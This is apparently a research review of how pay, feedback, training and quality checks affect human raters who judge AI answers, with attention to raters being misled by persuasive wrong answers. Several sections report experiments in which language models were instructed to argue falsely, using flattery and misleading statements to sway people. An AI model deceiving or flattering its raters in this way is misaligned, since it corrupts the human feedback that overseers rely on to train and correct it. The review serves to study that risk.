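| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 50 cents instead of 1 cent | each correct maze | trace a path | accepted fewer wrong answers |
| Jain and colleagues | an hour's pay | at least 80% correct | search the web | no reduction in over-reliance |
| Beck and colleagues | £0.75 | a place in the top 10% | read a table and apply rules | no consistent effect |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | £6 | questioning that improved an AI | question the same AI | no significant effect |
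| Recchia and colleagues, second study | $15 | each correct answer | research a specialist question | little change, not randomised |

The size of the reward does not explain these results. The freelancers could earn 30 times as much for a correct answer as the people in the maze experiment, yet their accuracy barely changed. Legal questions took much longer than mazes, but the freelancers' bonus was still higher per minute. It came to about 75 cents for each minute of research, while people solved roughly one maze a minute for 50 cents each.

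Low odds of winning explain some of the failures better. People have little reason to work harder for a prize that goes to one person in ten, or one that depends on how well an AI imitates them. Participants in the maze experiment earned money for every correct answer, as did those in the film studies by Marcoccia and colleagues, where stakes of 10 cents an answer removed perhaps a quarter of the harm from wrong advice. But the freelancers were also paid for every correct answer, so poor odds cannot explain their result.

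The remaining difference is what people gained from checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. For someone who wants only to earn as much as possible for her effort, checking is worthwhile if

*B* × (*p*<sub>check</sub> − *p*<sub>follow</sub>) > *C*

Here *B* is the bonus for a correct answer, *C* is the cost of the effort in money, and the two probabilities are her chances of being right if she checks the AI and if she just follows it. Suppose that following the AI gives her an 80% chance of getting a maze right, and that tracing the path carefully raises this to 95%. Checking then adds 7.5 cents to her expected bonus when a correct maze pays 50 cents, but only 0.15 cents when it pays 1 cent, so she could easily decide to check for the larger bonus but not for the smaller one.

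For the legal and medical questions, following the AI gave a 75% chance of being right. If 20 minutes of research raised that to 78%, it would earn a freelancer only an extra 45 cents on average from the $15 bonus. The 78% is hypothetical and may be too high, since the freelancers who did the research were no more accurate than the AI. If checking does not improve the answer, a larger bonus cannot make it worthwhile.

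This fits the effort-and-skill account, because the large mazes took only time and concentration, but people lacked the knowledge they needed for the questions about surgery and the rules on emissions.

Making the AI's answers easier to check also did more than higher pay within the maze experiment itself. Highlighting the AI's path reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 2.47, compared with 0.93 on the same scale for the 50-cent reward. In another experiment, people accepted more wrong answers when the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right") than when it drew the path on the maze, and the written version was no better than no explanation. When the researchers changed the colour of the path after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. A language model's explanation is usually more like the written directions, because a reader has to work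 through it to find the error.

Showing raters both sides of a question can also expose a mistake. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. They were more accurate than the other participants on questions the AI got wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. In the study by Jain and colleagues, one group saw two sets of evidence and reasoning with opposite verdicts. They did not over-rely on the AI, but it did not help them when it was right, perhaps because they had twice as much to read and ignored the material. These results somewhat support the idea that comparing two responses protects raters against a persuasive wrong answer, with or without a bonus.

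### Crowd workers and professional raters

None of the people who could earn these bonuses were professional raters. The participants in the fact-checking, emissions and maze experiments, and in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, were crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through a website. The freelancers in the second study were the most like contracted raters. The researchers kept only those who had worked promptly and carefully on a trial version of the task. These freelancers then worked for several weeks and earned at least $840 if they finished. But the researchers did not train them in law, medicine or Lojban, and did not randomise their bonus.

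In the Google DeepMind study, some trained raters judged sentences for the answer key, and others wrote examples to train the AI fact-checker. Nobody tested how a bonus or a misleading verdict affected these raters' judgments. A brief search found no randomised tests of accuracy bonuses on professional raters, though some may exist, particularly unpublished ones inside companies.

A bonus might help professional raters more than it helped the crowd workers, because someone who knows the rules on emissions can turn extra effort into correct answers. But it might also help them less, because they may already be working carefully to keep their jobs.

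## Feedback on errors and rater training

Bonuses rarely helped people who lacked the knowledge to find an error, but employers can try to supply that knowledge. They can tell raters the right answer after each judgment, teach them beforehand what to look for, or give everyone the same scoring standard. Training courses often combine these methods, though each could have a different effect.

| What the rater receives | What it could improve | How it could fail |
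|---|---|---|
| The right answer after each judgment | Discernment, and knowledge of which sources to trust | She learns who is usually right, but not how to find an error |
| Instruction beforehand | Discernment, if she learns to find evidence or flaws | She becomes more suspicious of true and false claims alike |
| A shared scoring standard | Agreement with other raters, and accuracy if the standard is sound | All the raters make the same mistake |

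### Why feedback sometimes lowers performance

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 comparisons from experiments on feedback. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but lowered it in more than a third of the comparisons.

They proposed that feedback works best when it directs people's attention to the details of the task, and less well when it makes them think about themselves. "The leaflet gives a maximum dose of 200 mg, so this answer is wrong" gives a rater information she can use on the next medical question. "You are in the bottom fifth of our raters" makes her think about her standing. Both praise and discouragement weakened the effect of feedback, so hurt feelings can't be the whole explanation.

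In the experiments reviewed, feedback worked better when it gave participants the correct answers than when it told them only how well they had done. But the review covers performance on many kinds of task, and a person who gets better at a task may still be easy to mislead.

### Feedback about an AI that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether feedback protects people from a persuasive AI. In the first three of their four experiments, university students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, logic and probability, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. The students knew the model might sometimes be wrong.

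The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most informative because the researchers assigned feedback at random. On the first four questions, the AI always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. After each question, students in the feedback groups saw the correct answer and whether they had chosen it.

On the fifth question, the AI always argued for the wrong answer. This was the question the student had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Some students had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. The table shows the percentage who switched to the wrong answer. The researchers estimate that only about 3% would have switched by chance.

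| Advice on the first four questions | Switched, no feedback (%) | Switched, feedback (%) | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, conversation | 48 | 21 | 0.44 |
| Always right, conversation | 38 | 67 | 1.76 |
| Always wrong, hint | 16 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Always right, hint | 19 | 25 | 1.32 |

Feedback cut the number of students misled by an AI with a bad record by 56%, but with only about 50 students in each group, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 75%. When the AI had been right before, feedback made students easier to mislead. Averaged over the two kinds of record, about 43% of the students who talked to the AI switched without feedback and 44% with it.

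This suggests that students learned how far to trust the adviser, but not how to spot a bad argument. They treated one-line hints similarly, even though these contained no argument to evaluate. This is a serious limitation for rating work. Modern language models answer most ordinary questions correctly, so feedback would mostly teach raters to trust them. A rater who compares unnamed models may not know which model's record the feedback describes.

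In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one that students had been unsure about, and the AI argued for whichever answer they had not chosen. After four wrong arguments in a row, the AI still persuaded 61% of students who received feedback, compared with 89% of those who did not. The researchers estimated that about 40% of unsure students would change their answers by chance. After subtracting this from both figures, the effect with feedback was roughly 0.4 times as large as the effect without it, about the same as in the third experiment. This comparison is weaker because the first two experiments took place at different times.

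Some students in these experiments had an adviser that was right on two of the first four questions. It persuaded 80% of the students who got feedback and 88% of those who didn't. Feedback therefore made little difference when the adviser had a mixed record, which is more realistic than four errors in a row.

Students without feedback noticed some of the AI's errors. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser as wrong more often than the always-right one, but followed both equally on the last question. In the third, they accepted the AI's false claims less often than its true ones during the first four questions (48% versus 81% when they had initially disagreed). Yet they did not become more suspicious of the AI itself.

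By contrast, people in the quiz by Liu and colleagues followed a misleading AI less as the quiz went on, even without feedback. Their prior knowledge may explain the difference. People working alone got about 70% of the quiz questions right, so an AI that contradicted them was often wrong. Jones and colleagues chose the early questions so that each student had been confidently right on half and confidently wrong on the other half, so a disagreement with the AI didn't help the student tell which of them was wrong. Raters who know a subject well may be able to adjust how much they trust an AI without feedback, but those working outside their field probably need to be told the answers.

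None of these students earned anything for a correct answer, so the experiments don't show how feedback would affect people who are also paid for accuracy.

### Games that teach manipulation techniques

Training can start before raters make any mistakes. In *Bad News*, a free online game, the player runs a fake news site and gains followers by using six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, attacks on opponents and trolling. The designers expected players to recognise these techniques later in real posts.

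In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) randomly assigned 196 people to play *Bad News* or an unrelated game. The *Bad News* players became better at spotting manipulation in 18 fake headlines. But someone who had become more suspicious of all headlines would also have done better.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. They used a method from signal detection theory that, unlike the d′ and c formulas, does not assume that the two bell curves have equal widths.

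When people rate headlines from 1 to 7, a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve can show how well they tell true headlines from false ones. Each point on the scale is used in turn as the threshold for calling a headline true. The curve plots the share of true headlines that pass each threshold against the share of false headlines that pass. The area under the curve measures discernment, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discernment.

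This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. It therefore measures something close to the task of a rater who picks the more accurate of two answers.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that the games did not improve discernment when the true and false headlines were comparable. Players rated all news as less believable. Four research teams later repeated the experiment by Basol and colleagues with more true posts and reached the same conclusion. In all four replications, the game reduced belief in true posts as much or nearly as much as belief in false posts.

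The choice of true headlines matters because a more suspicious player may still accept obviously true ones. If a test combines implausible false headlines with familiar facts, her ratings fall only for the false headlines, and general suspicion looks like better discernment. To distinguish the two, a test needs true headlines that sound as doubtful as the false ones.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) later reached a more favourable conclusion in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. The analysis used much more data than the earlier reanalysis of five studies, but a larger sample cannot make up for true headlines that were too easy to recognise. One of the researchers, Sander van der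 Linden, had also worked on several of the original studies of *Bad News*.

The two sides also disagree about how harmful extra suspicion is. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting the truth can be worse than believing a falsehood, for example when people reject good evidence that a vaccine works. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, reply that people still believe a true headline if its rating drops from 6.5 to 6 out of 7. They also cite British research that linked belief in false news to lower vaccine uptake but found no such link for belief in true news.

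That reply is somewhat convincing when applied to the public, but less so when applied to raters. General suspicion does not help a rater choose between two answers, and it can make her reject good answers when she judges them one at a time.

### Adding feedback to the games

Leder and colleagues also ran six experiments to test whether feedback would make the games more useful. In the first, 191 people played *Bad News* and then rated 12 new posts. After each post, half of them learned whether it was real or fake, which technique it used, and whether their rating was right. A week later, everyone rated another set of posts, which they had seen before the game. Nobody had received the correct answers for this set, so the feedback group could not do better by remembering them.

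The feedback group rated misinformation as 0.56 standard deviations less reliable, and real news as 1.03 standard deviations more reliable, than people who had only played the game. These effects are large, but the test included only three real posts. Participants also got positive feedback only for ratings near the ends of the scale, so the exercise may have taught them to give more extreme ratings.

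The second experiment compared three kinds of feedback in just over 300 British participants. The figures are differences, in standard deviations, from people who only played the game, again measured after a week.

| Feedback after each post | Change for misinformation | Change for real news |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | −0.35 | +0.47 |
| Right or wrong, with the ideal extreme rating | −0.71 | +0.74 |
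| Right or wrong, with the manipulation technique | −0.21 | +0.41 |

Showing people the ideal rating produced the strongest results, though some of that gain may only reflect how they used the scale. Teaching them about the technique did not add to the benefit of simple feedback, and the effect of this teaching on misinformation was the only one in the table that could easily be due to chance. Leder and colleagues suggest that people may have focused on guessing the technique and paid less attention to whether the post was reliable.

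The other four experiments collected data inside *Bad News* and a similar game, *Harmony Square*. Players rated headlines before and after the game. Two of the experiments compared versions of the game with and without feedback. The feedback told players whether each of four or five other headlines was misleading and explained why. The table shows the average change on a seven-point scale.

| Game | Feedback | Misinformation | Real news | Gap between them |
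|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square* | no | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| *Harmony Square* | yes | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| *Bad News* | no | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| *Bad News* | yes | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |

Without feedback, the games made players more suspicious of nearly everything, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had described. With feedback, players became better at recognising real news, but their belief in misinformation fell less than it did without feedback. One likely reason is that the exercise warned players who rejected a real headline not to be too sceptical.

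The benefit of feedback looks more modest when measured by the area under the ROC curve, which increased by 0.39 standard deviations in *Harmony Square* but by only 0.06 in *Bad News*. The researchers did not randomly assign players to the two versions, and they collected the data in different months, so the gain is not well established in either game. In *Bad News*, the gain is so small that it would hardly help someone choose between two answers.

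Leder and colleagues always combined feedback with a game. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment*, tested practice with feedback but without the game *Bad News*. Participants judged a series of true and fake headlines, learned the right answer after each one, and then judged new headlines. They did no better than people who had received no training. Practice on a short series of headlines may teach little that helps with new ones, because each headline depends on different facts.

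### Leaving the page to check

Lateral reading, the habit of checking a page against other sites, lets people find facts they do not know. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew described it after watching professional fact-checkers, historians and university students evaluate websites. The fact-checkers quickly left a page to investigate it elsewhere, while the others often stayed and were misled by a professional design or an official-looking name.

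In a 2022 study of 499 American high-school students, Wineburg and colleagues found that those who had six lessons improved more at judging online sources than those who had ordinary classes. Six lessons are far more training than the 11-second pop-up that Panizza and colleagues tested, which may explain why the lessons had a clearer effect.

For raters, the method has an advantage over learning to recognise manipulation, because it can expose a false claim in an honest-sounding answer. But it takes time. Most answers from a language model have no author or publisher to investigate, so the rater has to search for each important claim, and a search may not settle a specialist question. The freelancers who spent 20 minutes researching each question for Recchia and colleagues still did no better than the AI.

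### Recognising machine-written text

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Elizabeth Clark and colleagues trained people to recognise machine-written stories, news articles and recipes. Without training, people could not distinguish human writing from text by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. After short training with instructions or examples, they were right at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

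Feedback worked better in a more recent study. Jiří Milička and colleagues (2025) asked Czech speakers to tell human writing from text by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Those who learned the right answer after each attempt became more accurate and better at knowing when they were likely to be wrong.

Being able to recognize an AI offers little protection against persuasion. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 94% of the people who talked to an AI correctly identified it as one, and it still usually persuaded them. Many raters already know that a machine wrote everything they read, but they still need to know which of its claims are false.

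### Shared standards for scoring

Employers often want raters to agree with one another, but agreement is a poor guide to accuracy when a message misleads most of them. Suppose each rater chooses the correct one of two answers with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two raters agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If 70% of raters choose correctly, two raters picked at random agree 58% of the time. If a persuasive false answer cuts that share to 20%, agreement rises to 68% because most raters now make the same mistake.

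Research on workplace appraisal offers a way to teach raters a standard and check how accurately they apply it. In frame-of-reference training, managers learn which aspects of performance to score and see examples of good, average and poor behaviour for each. They then score practice cases, often on video, and compare their scores with those of experts, while the trainer explains the differences. Because participants learn the right scores for the practice cases, researchers test them on other cases.

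David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt pooled the early experiments in 1994 and found that this training raised accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations, which makes the average trained appraiser more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones. In 2012, Sylvia Roch and colleagues found an average effect of 0.50 in a larger set of studies, which lowers that figure to about 69%.

Accuracy in these studies usually means closeness to scores agreed by experts. Researchers measure closeness in several ways, some of which matter more than others for preference ratings. An appraiser who scores everyone one point too high is inaccurate but still ranks people correctly. Ranking the second-best employee first is a different kind of error, which would also lead a rater to choose the worse of two AI answers. A gain in overall accuracy can come from correcting either kind of error.

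These are still among the most encouraging results on training, because people apply what they learned to new cases. But nobody in a typical appraisal experiment tries to persuade the appraiser to give the wrong score, so the results cannot show what share of persuasion's effect would remain after training. That would depend heavily on the standard raters are taught. Requiring them to verify the central claim before they consider style could reduce the influence of fluent writing, but rewarding thorough and confident answers could make a persuasive falsehood score even higher. The experts who write the standard may also be misled, and training would then spread their error to all the raters.

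### How long training lasts and what it covers

The gains from feedback in the first two experiments by Leder and colleagues lasted at least a week. Other research on inoculation suggests that the benefit can fade quickly unless people practise immediately after the lesson. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found that texts and videos could remain effective for about a month, while the effect of games faded sooner, and that reminders that refreshed people's memory of the lesson helped. According to *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, an earlier study detected effects of *Bad News* for up to 13 weeks in people who received regular reminders. Raters who work for months would probably need repeated training.

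It is less clear whether training helps against arguments unlike those in the lesson. Most tests of *Bad News* used posts that researchers had written using the six techniques the game teaches, so good results show that players can recognise a familiar technique in a new example. *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups* (Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2024) found that the game also helped against false claims that seemed to come from news outlets on the player's own political side, but it did not test a new kind of argument.

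Newer games also teach players about particular manipulation techniques. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* describes a game that covers emotional stories, fake expertise, conspiracy theories and the idea that natural things are always better. A false explanation of a physics problem may use none of these techniques.

In the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected, an AI arguing for a wrong answer nearly always made false statements, and it often used mathematics or scientific principles to support them. It was more successful when it flattered people or made true but misleading statements, and less successful when it appealed to authority. These are correlations, and people who were already persuaded may have invited more flattery. Still, training raters to notice angry language and conspiracy theories would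 do little to help them find a wrong number in a polite calculation.

Training raters to recognize an AI's habits can also go out of date. On comparable questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations, while its successor GPT-5 did so in only 8%. But when arguing for a wrong answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. Raters trained on GPT-4.5's habits would have learned to look for flattery, which was much less common in GPT-5.

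Knowledge of a subject should help for longer, but the evidence from these experiments is mixed. Students who rated themselves as more experienced in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly on their own, yet they were no harder to persuade. Few of them claimed advanced knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about real experts. Similarly, practised fact-checking raters at Google DeepMind became much better at judging sentences without help but still followed the AI's wrong verdicts.

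## What annotation jobs pay for, teach and check

Bonuses for correct answers and feedback on errors can protect ratings only if annotation jobs include them, and few employers say whether theirs do. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined 200 papers that applied machine learning, 45 of which used new human labels. None of the 45 reported paying labellers money. Ten made them co-authors, four used volunteers and 31 gave no information. Evidence about jobs rating AI output comes from a few papers by AI laboratories, hiring platforms' published terms, and press reports, some based on leaked documents.

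### OpenAI's early rating teams

The fullest accounts of annotation jobs are several years old. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI hired people through the freelance site Upwork and two labelling companies to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Raters earned an hourly wage, so neither speed nor correctness changed their pay directly, but both affected whether they kept the job. During paid training, raters judged a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they learned at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and matched the researchers' choices often enough, and later dismissed the weakest.

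Feedback continued after training. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, and the researchers could show raters where they had disagreed with others. They also ran a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. In a later OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often gave detailed comments on the first rater's work, and the first could reply.

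The summary task was also unusually easy to check, because the original post was short and on the screen. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. But most comparisons went to a single rater, so if a fluent summary misled her, there were no other ratings to outweigh hers.

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues needed raters who could judge answers to almost any request. They chose contractors partly by how often their rankings matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. OpenAI told these contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they labelled training data, but usually to put truthfulness first in the final evaluations. A rater labelling training data could therefore notice a false claim in a very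 helpful answer and still follow her instructions by preferring it, so paying her for accuracy would have conflicted with those instructions.

### Crowd workers

The Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues is the best recent record of crowd workers checking AI output. Participants outside the bonus groups earned an hourly wage, whatever they answered. All participants took a tutorial and a short quiz that tested whether they understood the instructions. The quiz gave immediate feedback, and they had to answer every question correctly before they could start work. The researchers asked them to put quality before quantity. Participants averaged 13 to 25 ratings an hour, or roughly one sentence every two to five minutes.

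Some researchers pay crowd workers for correct labels. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, earned $4.25 for half an hour plus a bonus of 2 cents for each correct label, up to $1.58. The researchers could offer this bonus because they already knew the correct labels, which a company that buys labels usually doesn't.

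### Contracted generalists

Many companies hire raters on longer contracts without requiring expertise in the subjects they judge. GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, employs thousands of them in the United States. According to a *Guardian* report by Varsha Bansal, reprinted by Casilli (2025) in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, raters of Google's Gemini had dozens of tasks a day and ten minutes for each. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that they earn $16 to $21 an hour. Google told the *Guardian* that the ratings help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a persuasive wrong answer that fooled these raters would distort Google's measurements without directly training the model to repeat it.

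Some deadlines have been much shorter. OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans* recounts a 2023 Bloomberg report that Google's contract workers had as little as three minutes to check an answer. The subjects ranged from medication doses to state laws, and the workers had no specific expertise in them. Crowd workers in the Google DeepMind study needed about three minutes for one sentence.

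Other companies pay by the task. Mindrift, a platform that hires freelancers for AI training, pays a fixed amount for each task that passes a quality check, however long it took, so faster contributors earn more per hour, according to its guide. TELUS Digital estimates earnings of $14 an hour in its *Content Reviewer* listing, but pay depends on the number of tasks completed and may vary with quality and productivity.

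Suppose a task pays $10 if the work passes a quality check. A careful rater takes half an hour and passes 95% of the time, so she earns $19 an hour. Another rater skims and finishes in 12 minutes. If he passes 80% of the time, he earns $40 an hour, and skimming pays better unless his pass rate falls below 38%. This invented example leaves out the risk that a careless rater will lose access to the work, and it assumes that reviewers can recognise careless work. If reviewers believe the same persuasive but wrong answer, reviewing more often will not reward the rater who checked it.

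Looking things up can also cost a rater money. A journalist interviewed by Nieman Lab scored chatbot replies against a rubric on the platform Outlier, mostly in 30-minute blocks for $17 to $20 an hour. Another Outlier worker complained in an anonymous Glassdoor review, *Pitiful pay and lack of tasks* (2025), that tasks required checking answers against other web pages, but that time on those pages, about half the work, was unpaid. A second Glassdoor reviewer, in *Not a scam, but still not great*, reported being unable to ask for feedback on a task to be explained. Single anonymous complaints are weak evidence, but unpaid checking would be a serious defect, because the raters who searched most carefully would earn the least per hour.

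### OpenAI's current contractors

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) described leaked documents about a project in which OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* describes the steps. A contractor reads the user's prompt and sums up in a sentence what the user wants. She then compares four replies, notes at least three ways in which they meet or miss the intended behaviour, scores each from 1 to 7 and justifies her choice in writing. Medical, legal and financial answers without sources call for extra care.

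The contractors flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, which infers that other teams probably grade it. One contractor said the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* lists less sycophancy, fewer emojis and more restrained language among the project's targets.

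These instructions could make flattery less effective, because raters have to mark it down. But a calm, professional reply that contains a false claim would satisfy most of these criteria. Its final score would depend on what the other teams check and how OpenAI combines their ratings, neither of which is public.

OpenAI's projects also have reviewers who audit other contractors. They check for AI use, among other things, as Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. A contractor quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* called using AI "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Reviewers treat an unusually fast turnaround as a warning sign, which gives raters some reason not to rush. Reviewers may not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, in case the explanation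 helps people hide their use of it.

The ban keeps one source of persuasive advice out of the work, but a rater who writes every word herself can still be wrong. Audits can also miss carelessness. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI firms, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output.

### Credentialed experts

Professionals with relevant qualifications earn much more. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that jobs from Mercor, a company that recruits people for AI training, pay $105 an hour on average. Its "generalists" earn $50, and psychiatry experts can earn up to $350. Recruiters have offered civil rights lawyers $400, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. PYMNTS adds that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, so the site where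 someone was recruited is no longer a good guide to their skills.

A lawyer paid $400 an hour earns the same for a wrong rating as for a right one, unless someone notices the error and ends her contract.

Experts may also work under tight time limits. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (October 2026) describes a freelance communications specialist who rated for a leading AI laboratory through a recruitment platform. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Under that rule, an expert who stops to check a doubtful claim risks losing her fee for the task.

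The table compares the three groups. "Not documented" means that a brief search found no public record.

| | Crowd workers | Contracted generalists | Credentialed experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does pay depend on correctness? | In some research studies | Not documented | Not documented |
| Does pay depend on speed? | Not under hourly pay | Yes, where pay is per task | Yes, where clients withhold pay for slow work |
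| Does agreement with others matter? | Not documented | OpenAI used it to select raters (2020–2022) and to keep them (2020) | Not documented |
| Does a reviewer's approval matter? | Past approval can decide who gets work | Some platforms pay only for approved tasks | Mercor removes people who use AI; otherwise not documented |
| Do raters learn of their errors? | In a quiz before the task | On some projects, through researchers or reviewers | Not documented |
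| May they look things up? | Yes, in the Google DeepMind study | Some projects seem to require it | Mercor bans language models; otherwise not documented |
| How long does a task take? | About 2 to 5 minutes for one sentence | Limits of 3 or 10 minutes; some work in 30-minute blocks | Limits exist, but their length is not documented |

The most important gap is in the first row. No public source found for this report shows that contracted raters' ordinary pay depends on whether their judgments are true. Raters have other reasons to be accurate, such as keeping their jobs, but those depend on how the employer detects mistakes.

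### Gold items

Employers can detect mistakes by mixing gold items, which have known answers, into the ordinary tasks. If raters can't tell which items are gold, paying or dismissing them based on their scores on those items gives them a reason to be careful with every item.

An answer key requires someone to know the answers already, but developers hire raters for questions they have not answered themselves. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, notes that its comparisons had no unambiguous correct answer, especially when the two outputs were similar. Employers can use their own staff's preferences as the key, but those are uncertain too. In the summary project, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of a sample of comparisons. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, so a key that several people have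 debated is better than one person's choice.

Gold items can also test for the wrong errors. Suppose a rater judges 100 comparisons, ten of which are gold items with an obvious flaw, such as a wrong date. In 20 of the other 90, the worse answer contains a persuasive falsehood that nobody at the company has noticed. If she catches every wrong date but believes every falsehood, she gets 20 of the real comparisons wrong and still has a perfect score on the gold items, so a bonus based on that score would reward her for checking dates.

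Employers could improve the test by writing persuasive wrong answers to questions they have already settled, as researchers do in persuasion experiments. Raters who accepted these answers would lose money or receive feedback. The test would still leave out questions that the employer's own experts cannot answer, which become more common as AI systems take on harder work.

### Paying for agreement

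When nobody knows the answer, an employer can compare raters with one another. Suppose five raters judge the same pair of answers independently and the majority decides. If each has a 0.4 chance of error, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

The vote corrects some individual mistakes. Now suppose a persuasive message raises each rater's chance of error to 0.6. The majority is then wrong with probability 0.68. The message added 20 percentage points to each rater's error and about 37 to the majority's. Extra raters make the problem worse:

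| Each rater's chance of error | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 25 wrong | Chance that a correct answer matches a random colleague's | Chance that a wrong answer matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The last two columns show what happens if the employer pays for agreement. At 10 cents per match, a correct answer earns an average of 6 cents without the message and 4 cents with it, while a wrong answer earns 6 cents with it. The raters who resisted the message earn less, and their records look worse.

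How much this harms resistant raters depends on how often such messages appear. A rater who always resists will match her colleagues on 40% of the misleading items, and one who always gives in will match on 60%. If one item in ten is misleading and the two raters do equally well on the rest, their overall agreement rates differ by only two percentage points. An employer would be unlikely to dismiss the resistant rater over such a small gap, but the majority verdicts on the misleading items would still usually be wrong.

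Real raters make many of the same mistakes as each other. In the first experiment by Jain and colleagues, majority voting over about 5.5 ratings per sentence raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%. If the raters had erred independently and every sentence had been equally difficult, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Difficult sentences could explain the shortfall without any persuasion, but they are also where raters find a confident falsehood hardest to reject.

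Agreement was also a poor guide to useful data in the summary project. The reward model did not improve when Stiennon and colleagues left out the raters with lower agreement rates. No public source found for this report describes paying raters of AI output for each match, so the arithmetic is mainly a warning about majority votes and dismissing people who disagree.

### Confident wording and missed errors

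*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is an early study of how wording affects raters. The researchers told language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either an authoritative, persuasive tone or a cautious, uncertain one. Crowd workers from Prolific, who did not see these instructions, marked whether each response contained factual errors. The researchers carefully marked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rate.

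The crowd workers underestimated the rate of factual errors, more so for assertive responses and less so for cautious ones. The cautious tone led them to think those responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

Carelessness is a poor explanation, because the workers all had perfect approval records from earlier tasks and did well on an attention check. The researchers sometimes showed them a response that belonged to a different request, and workers gave it the lower score more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these responses as containing more factual errors, although the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their overall impression of a response seems to have affected what they believed about its facts.

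This experiment measures an effect close to the one that matters for training data, since the workers were rating AI output and had nobody to argue with. Its weak point is the benchmark, because the researchers knew what they expected to find and may have caught more errors by spending longer looking. All the workers came from Prolific, so the experiment cannot show whether trained raters would be less affected by tone.

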